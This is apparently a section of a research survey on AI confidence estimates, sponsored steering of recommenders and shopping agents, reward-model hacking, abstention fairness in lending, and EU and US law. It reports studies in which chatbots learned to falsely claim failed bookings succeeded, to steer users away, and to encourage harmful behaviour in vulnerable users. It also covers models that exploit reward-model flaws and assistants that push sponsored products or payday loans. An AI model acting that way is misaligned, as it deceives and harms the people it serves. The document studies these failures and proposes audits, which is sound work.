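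An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows this in a simulation with invented shoppers and payoffs. In one example, headphones B are more comfortable than headphones A but much worse on another feature, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about that other feature truthfully answers "comfort", as does one who cares mostly about comfort. A recommender given only this answer picks B for both, although A is worth 0.76 to the first shopper and B only 0.52.

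Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to leave out the rival's advantage, even though it wasn't told which product was sponsored. Only telling the questioning model that the platform benefited from one product had no effect. The simulation shows that questions can steer recommendations, but it provides no evidence that models steer them this way without explicit instructions.

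A language model judged a sample of 20 steered conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five left the simulated shopper worse off by more than the study's tolerance of 0.05. When the same model checked the whole conversation to see whether the question had covered the relevant trade-off, it marked all 20 as failures, which a check of the recommendations alone would have missed.

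### Agents that shop on a person's behalf

A shop can influence an AI agent that buys on a customer's behalf, even though the customer avoids the sales pitch. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose from eight products on a mock shopping page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to isolate the effect of each.

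All three models favoured the top row. The researchers estimate that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4%. An unbiased agent would choose each 12.5% of the time. The models were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" tag and more likely to choose those with an "Overall Pick" badge. Telling them to ignore position didn't significantly reduce its effect. Newer models may behave differently, since one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Shuffling the products before asking again would show whether position is driving an agent's choice.

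*CAVEAT* (2026) describes a harder test shop, whose platform favours its own products through rankings, badges and preselected extras. The shop's low-stock and popularity messages match its catalogue, so an agent that fact-checked them would find nothing wrong, even though the platform displays them to promote its own goods.

### Where doubt about the shopper helps

The best case for uncertainty estimates here is that they can show when a system knows too little about a person to advise them. Li's simulation includes a check of this kind:

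1. Take every set of preferences that fits the shopper's answer.
2. For each possible choice, find the most the shopper could lose by it, compared with their best option, under any of those preferences.
3. Pick the choice with the smallest such loss.
4. Certify it if that loss is at most 0.05. Otherwise, ask another question.

The check certified 34 of 40 recommendations after neutral questions but only 16 of 40 after steered ones. As an alarm for steering, it would have caught 60% of the steered cases and raised false alarms in 15% of the neutral ones. This is promising, but any question that reveals too little could set off the alarm, even if it was only clumsy. The check withheld certification in 12 of the 16 steered cases in which the sponsored product really was best. It also needs an exact formula for what the shopper values, which no real shop has.

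When the check failed, asking a second, neutral question removed nearly all the simulated loss. Asking the neutral question at the start worked equally well. Doubt about preferences is therefore a good reason to ask another question, as long as someone without a stake in the sale chooses it.

Uncertainty estimates can also flag unreliable rankings. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, by Sah, Lian and colleagues, describes a 2025 study by Kweon and colleagues in which language models recommended films and groceries. Small changes to the prompt greatly changed the lists, and rankings tended to be worse when entropy was higher. This supports using entropy to decide when to trust a list less, although entropy is difficult to estimate because even 25 titles have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orders.

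Steering a recommender toward one product can lower the entropy of its choices. Suppose five books suit a shopper equally well and a neutral recommender puts each first 20% of the time. The entropy of its first choice is 2.32 bits. If the shop instructs it to promote one book, it might put that book first 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, which reduces the entropy to 0.32 bits. A system that treated low entropy as a sign of reliability would rate the steered recommendation as more reliable than the neutral one.

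Agents that carry out tasks raise a similar problem. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), uncertainty measures distinguished failed tasks from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. This could help a customer whose agent has booked the wrong date. But if the operator instructs the agent to sell a sponsored flight, a sale counts as a success, so the monitor has no failure to detect.

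### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Uncertainty estimates can also be useful during training. Engineers train a network, called a reward model, on people's preferences to score a chatbot's replies, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Past a certain point, the chatbot may keep raising its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes while its replies get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

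Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starts. They compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R₅: taking the mean R̄, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

R̄ − λ × (1/5) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Here is how the rules would treat three invented replies to a shopper, with λ = 0.5:

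| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest comparison | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sales pitch that exploits a flaw in one reward model | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| Sales pitch that exploits a flaw in all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the second reply above the honest comparison, while the two cautious rules reject it. All three rules prefer the third reply.

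The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 replies to each prompt, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

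Later theory helps explain both the success and its limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training on an averaged reward carries over to the true reward if the two are close. But as with other ensembles, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which had already found that ensembles were more useful when their members differed before preference training began, but that some flaws shared by every member remained.

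Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because each score is the reply's true quality plus that reward model's error. Five reward models will all give a reply a 9 if its true quality is 9 and none of them errs, or if its true quality is 6 and they all overrate it by 3. No calculation on the scores can separate these cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality. Searching through more replies makes the problem worse, because the system has more chances to find one that every reward model overrates. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the average overestimate grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of replies, so going from 10 replies to 1,000 raises it by 73%.

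Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems using the average judgement of four evaluators from different model families. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the scores the evaluators gave kept rising.

A shop that trained several reward models on its customers' ratings could easily give them all the same error. Most of the persuaded readers didn't notice any bias, and people who used a chatbot rated the experience higher than those who used search. If customers give high ratings to conversations that steered them, reward models trained on those ratings will learn to score such conversations highly too, and nothing in the ratings would make their scores differ.

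### Manipulation learned from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned an extreme form of sycophancy, encouraging drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who wanted approval for it.

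When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and treated nearly everyone else properly. A model that predicted users' ratings could be calibrated even for that 2%, because those users did give a thumbs-up. Checking calibration within small groups therefore wouldn't help if approval is the wrong thing to predict.

Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, it led the chatbot to stop falsely claiming success and instead steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

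The users were simulated, and some were designed to reward bad advice, so the results don't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to check a chatbot's replies in conversations about public policy for manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model found them in 30.3% of replies when the researchers explicitly told the chatbot to use them and in 8.8% when they did not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common techniques, but people exposed to them were less likely to change their beliefs. Counting such techniques therefore doesn't measure how much a conversation influences someone.

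### A test that nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have directly tested whether a model's confidence can reveal that it is steering a person. Li's certificate comes closest, but it measures uncertainty about a simulated shopper's preferences, and the study wasn't designed to detect steering.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give a model the same shopping requests with and without instructions to promote a product, then measure how well its token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement across samples each separate the two sets of replies. The test should include cases where the sponsored product is the best choice, so that a detector can't score well just by flagging every sponsored recommendation. A probe on the model's internal signals might do better than these measures, because the instructions to promote are part of the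 model's input. But the probe would be a detector trained on examples of steering, not a measure of confidence.

### Changing what the system aims for

If the trouble lies in the system's objective, remedies have to expose or change that objective. Disclosure is the most familiar remedy, but labels lowered the rate of sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%. Given the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help a little. The comparison is also imperfect because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the other. Disclosure may still affect how people see the assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosure lowered trust by making the AI seem less neutral.

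Allouah and colleagues found that AI shopping agents penalise products tagged "Sponsored", but a shop could avoid that penalty by giving a favoured product an endorsement badge instead.

An outcome audit tests the effect of a commercial incentive directly. The auditor changes which product has a sponsor, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the advice changes. With 400 conversations in each group, as in the book experiment, the margin of error on each rate is four or five percentage points, which is small enough to detect persuasion as strong as the chatbots'. The audit would miss steering aimed at 2% of users, because that can't change the overall rate by more than 2 points, so auditors would need to test vulnerable users separately.

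Audits can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight tests on twelve models. At first, a limit on the length of the judging model's output made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight less often than in the original study (45% compared with about 71%), perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model. Auditors should therefore publish their code, and someone should repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

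Separating advice from sales would remove the conflict of interest. The book experiment indirectly supports this, since sponsors gained little from the first position when they had no influence over the chatbot's words. Li's results suggest that the separation also has to cover the assistant's questions, because a recommender with no information about the sponsor still served the sponsor's interest.

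*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market in which software representing a platform and its sellers learned by trial and error to exploit an AI shopper's biases. When both learned, consumer value (quality minus price) fell by 37.1%. When the platform had to rank products by quality and only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%. That gain depends on the assumption that better sellers can invest more in their descriptions, and the AI shopper was a formula instead of a real model. Still, the results suggest that changing how a platform ranks products could protect consumers more than policing each seller's wording.

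Separation has a drawback if advertising pays for the service. *Monetizing Intelligence* presents a theoretical model in which some users who see adverts are better off than they would be if the platform offered only subscriptions.

Shoppers can also change the task by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When Maier and colleagues added this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. This is a large effect for one sentence, but the test had only two flights and an obvious price difference. The researchers don't expect price comparisons to stop models from promoting payday lenders, which the two OpenAI models did in all 200 trials with a user in financial trouble. A table comparing such lenders could still leave out the option of not borrowing.

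## Who bears the cost when a model is unsure, and what does the law require?

When a lender's model is unsure about an applicant and refers the file to staff, the lender pays for an underwriter's time. The applicant waits, may have to send more documents, and may lose the house they hoped to buy. These burdens can be reasonable if they help avoid mistakes, but some groups face them more often than others or get less protection in return.

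### Abstention can help one group and hurt another

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. The tasks were to identify hair colour in photographs, toxic online comments, types of bird, fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and whether one sentence follows from another. In the X-rays, the clue is a chest tube, which doctors use to drain the fluid. Models therefore tend to miss fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need treatment.

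The researchers grouped cases by the correct answer and whether the clue was present, then made the models abstain more often. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the worst-served group, accuracy fell on the hair-colour task, was mixed on the birds, comments and X-rays, and rose slowly on the sentences. When the sentence model answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. A risk-coverage curve for the whole population would show only the rise in average accuracy.

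They also proved when this happens in a simplified setting. Give each prediction a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, abstaining more raises accuracy when the model is right about more than half the group to begin with, and lowers it otherwise. Here are three invented groups, with a model that answers only when it is at least 88% confident:

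| Accuracy without abstention | Share of the group answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

*Calculated for normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, measuring confidence as half the natural logarithm of the odds.*

The gap between the 80% and 60% groups grows to 25 points, and the 40% group gets worse answers than before. A yes-or-no model can be wrong about most of a group here because the groups are partly defined by the true outcome. For a lender, such a group might be renters who would have repaid, and a model that treats renting as a strong sign of default could be wrong about most of them.

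None of the five datasets concerns lending, and the researchers chose them because earlier work had found misleading clues in them. It is therefore an open question how often abstention widens gaps in credit decisions.

### Attempts to share the doubt more evenly

Jones and colleagues trained models to reduce the highest loss among the groups instead of the average loss over all cases. Abstention then improved every group's accuracy at more similar rates, though small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method requires a group label for each training case, which a lender may not record.

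*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets a company set a separate referral rate for each group while equalising the groups' shares of favourable decisions among automated cases. It assumes that staff will judge the referred cases accurately and fairly. If staff refuse one group more often without good reason, equal referral rates move the unfairness to a later stage.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes referring predictions that look unfair as well as those that are uncertain. The system finds groups that get worse predictions than otherwise similar people, then compares each person in those groups with their closest matches. If a refusal is confident but looks unfair, the system sends it to staff with an explanation. If a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses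 it automatically, on the reasoning that it is probably wrong. Automatic reversal is hard to justify in lending, because it could approve a loan the borrower can't repay without anyone reviewing the decision.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) found in *FairlyUncertain* that letting a model abstain from uncertain predictions lowered error but did not reduce the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups. Abstaining removes only the uncertain predictions, so any differences between groups in the confident ones remain.

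Small groups are also likely to get less certain predictions, because the model has few examples of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes deciding such cases based on the broader groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out any fair, consistent prediction. This would spare some people a delay but could misjudge those who differ from the broader group, which is also why subgroup calibration is necessary.

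### Equally accurate models, different answers

An applicant's result can also depend on which version of a model the lender happened to train, because models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whom one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve. The applicant may reasonably question whether the refusal was justified.

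Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured this on two credit datasets. They trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in one missing training record, and compared 24 at a time.

| | German Credit | Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the 24 disagreed, different starting weights | 57.0% | 8.2% |
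| Some of the 24 disagreed, one record missing | 26.2% | 3.1% |
| Ensemble of 10 abstained | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Ensemble of 20 abstained | 16.5% | 2.3% |

*Results from Black and colleagues, as shares of test cases. The ensembles combine networks with different starting weights.*

The German figure is unusually high, probably because the dataset has only 800 records. It includes every applicant for whom even one of the 24 networks disagrees with the rest. When only one disagrees, two networks picked at random would differ on that applicant just 8% of the time, so the figure doesn't mean that retraining would change 57% of decisions.

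This difference in measurement helps explain conflicting findings on race. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) tested whether at least one model with nearly the best accuracy would change a person's predicted risk of violent reoffending in the US. That was true for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used related data but measured how often two retrained models agree. It found almost no difference by race, though about a quarter of all predictions were little better than a coin toss.

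*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also concludes that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case measures suggest. For someone applying to one lender, the chance that retraining the model would change the decision matters more than whether some other model would decide differently.

### Voting, averaging and abstaining

Black and colleagues propose letting the networks vote and abstaining unless the majority is unlikely to have arisen by chance. At their 5% significance level, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. An ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes on one side, and an ensemble of twenty needs at least fifteen.

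In tests, no two of these ensembles gave conflicting answers to the same case. But an ensemble of twenty can refuse someone whom five of its networks would approve. Larger ensembles abstain less partly because they accept smaller majorities, so their answers can be consistent even when their networks disagree considerably.

Cooper and colleagues set the required level of agreement directly. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, the chance that two different models agree is

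self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, at least 87 must agree before the system answers. The researchers tested this with random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 244,107 mortgage records from New York in 2017.

| False-negative rate | Single forest | Vote with abstention | Averaged first, then vote with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino applicants | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
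| Other applicants | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

*Results from Cooper and colleagues. A false negative is a positive outcome that the model predicts as negative. The abstaining systems' rates cover only the cases they answered.*

Both groups had fewer false negatives, but the gap between them grew from 0.7 points to 1.1 with voting and 2.2 with the averaged models. The system abstained at roughly equal rates for the two groups. Combining models into small ensembles before the vote made the system abstain less often but allowed more errors.

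Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the unfairness measured on standard benchmarks disappears once researchers account for this arbitrariness. But their error rates leave out the referred applicants, so the finding doesn't show that the whole lending process would be fair. Some referrals are still worthwhile. On an older income dataset, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the cases the system declined to answer, compared with 8% of those it answered.

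Not everyone accepts that choosing one of several good models is arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, so no model with nearly the best accuracy counts as arbitrary. This definition is reasonable from the lender's side, since equally accurate models may earn it similar profits, but it gives a refused applicant no reason for the lender's choice of model.

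### False doubt about chosen applicants

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company could also make its model unsure on purpose. In the paper's example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. It makes its model unsure about them, then sends them through a slow review with demanding requirements until many give up. The lender has few refusals on record, and the delays look like caution.

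The researchers tested the threat on image, income and credit data. In the credit test, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of cases. The model became much less confident about this group, but its accuracy there hardly changed (93.6% before, 93.7% after). Overall accuracy also stayed near 92%, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the manipulation.

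Calibration gives it away, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. In the credit test, the expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029. The researchers propose an audit based on this:

1. The auditor chooses a reference dataset with known outcomes and sets the largest acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy.
2. The lender commits to one model using a cryptographic method that prevents it from substituting another during the audit.
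3. The lender runs that model on the reference cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the scores came from the model without revealing its weights.
4. The proof also shows whether the gap in every confidence bin is within the limit.

For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For an image model that estimates age from faces, it took 333 seconds per case, so 10,000 cases would take more than five weeks.

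The main weakness is the reference data. A random sample of 10,000 similar applicants would include about 216 from the targeted group, but a sample from a place where they rarely apply might include almost none. The researchers confirmed that detection became less reliable as they removed more of the group. Suitable records could be hard to find because people who give up on an application leave no repayment history, so the auditor may need data from other lenders.

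A network can be badly calibrated without anyone tampering with it, so failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent. Passing shows only that the audited model is adequately calibrated on the reference cases. A lender could still apply a stricter confidence threshold to some applicants or review their files more slowly. Auditors should check for this by comparing referral rates, waiting times and abandoned applications across groups, which requires neither repayment data nor cryptography.

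### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties on these systems to 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use by then must meet the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so some borrowers may wait much longer for protection.

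The delay did not change what the duties require, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, a guide for banks and insurers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, where appropriate, information about performance for particular groups. These instructions go to the lender, not the borrower. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Lenders et al. point out that the Act gives little detail on how oversight should work.

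Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the decision's main elements, but it doesn't mention the model's confidence.

Another amendment may help with audits. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies using any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. Several remedies for unequal abstention require such data.

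The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort a person's decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that talks someone into a sponsored novel, but it might cover one that pushes a person in financial trouble toward a ruinous loan. Disclosure rules may not protect people where the ban doesn't apply, since "Sponsored" labels had little effect in the book experiment.

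### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

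In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely someone is to repay. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So a credit agency can't avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee formally makes the final choice.

The ruling protects people stuck in a slow review less. Article 22 treats human involvement as a safeguard, but in the scenario that Rabanser and colleagues describe, the lender stalls applicants by sending them to a human. If the reviewer really decides the case, Article 22 may not apply, however long the review takes.

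Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. That explanation could help someone challenge a wrong input, but the ruling doesn't oblige the company to reveal that another training run might have given a different answer.

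The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes somewhat further. A borrower can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part. They can also ask for a review and an explanation of the logic and risks involved. "Risks" might include the chance that the model is wrong, but the directive doesn't require the lender to give a figure for it.

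### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient, so saying that the model was unsure would probably not be either.

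The duty to give reasons is weaker when a lender asks for more information. The lender can send a notice listing what it still needs and setting a reasonable deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has no further duty to notify them or give reasons. A lender could therefore use a model's low confidence to justify burdensome requests and drive away unwanted applicants without explaining a refusal, though the ban on credit discrimination would still apply.

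Predictive multiplicity also makes the reasons given for a decision less dependable. On German Credit, Black and colleagues found that pairs of similarly accurate networks shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features for a prediction. A lender could honestly tell an applicant that their savings were the problem when another training run would have made their job the main reason, and the applicant might spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

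When a lender refuses credit because of information in a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. The score ranks the applicant by risk but doesn't show how reliable that ranking is.

### Does any of this require calibrated confidence?

None of these EU or US provisions explicitly requires a model's confidence to be calibrated, or requires a company to show it to the consumer. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest in the EU, since a provider could choose a calibration measure as one of its accuracy metrics. In the US, Regulation B requires a scoring system to be statistically sound and periodically revalidated if it uses the applicant's age as a predictive factor. That test concerns predictive ability, which a badly calibrated model can still have.

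Bank-capital law contains something like a calibration duty. EU banks that use their own models to set capital requirements must base estimated default probabilities on long-run default rates, and regularly compare those estimates with actual default rates in each risk grade. The aim is to ensure the bank can absorb its losses. Such a bank already has much of the data it would need to tell borrowers how often people with their risk grade default, but the capital rules don't require it to tell them.

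People who take financial advice from a chatbot have even less protection. The AI Act's high-risk list covers only two financial uses, credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, so general advice about a pension is not covered. Since August 2026, users have had a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, but not how often its answers are wrong.
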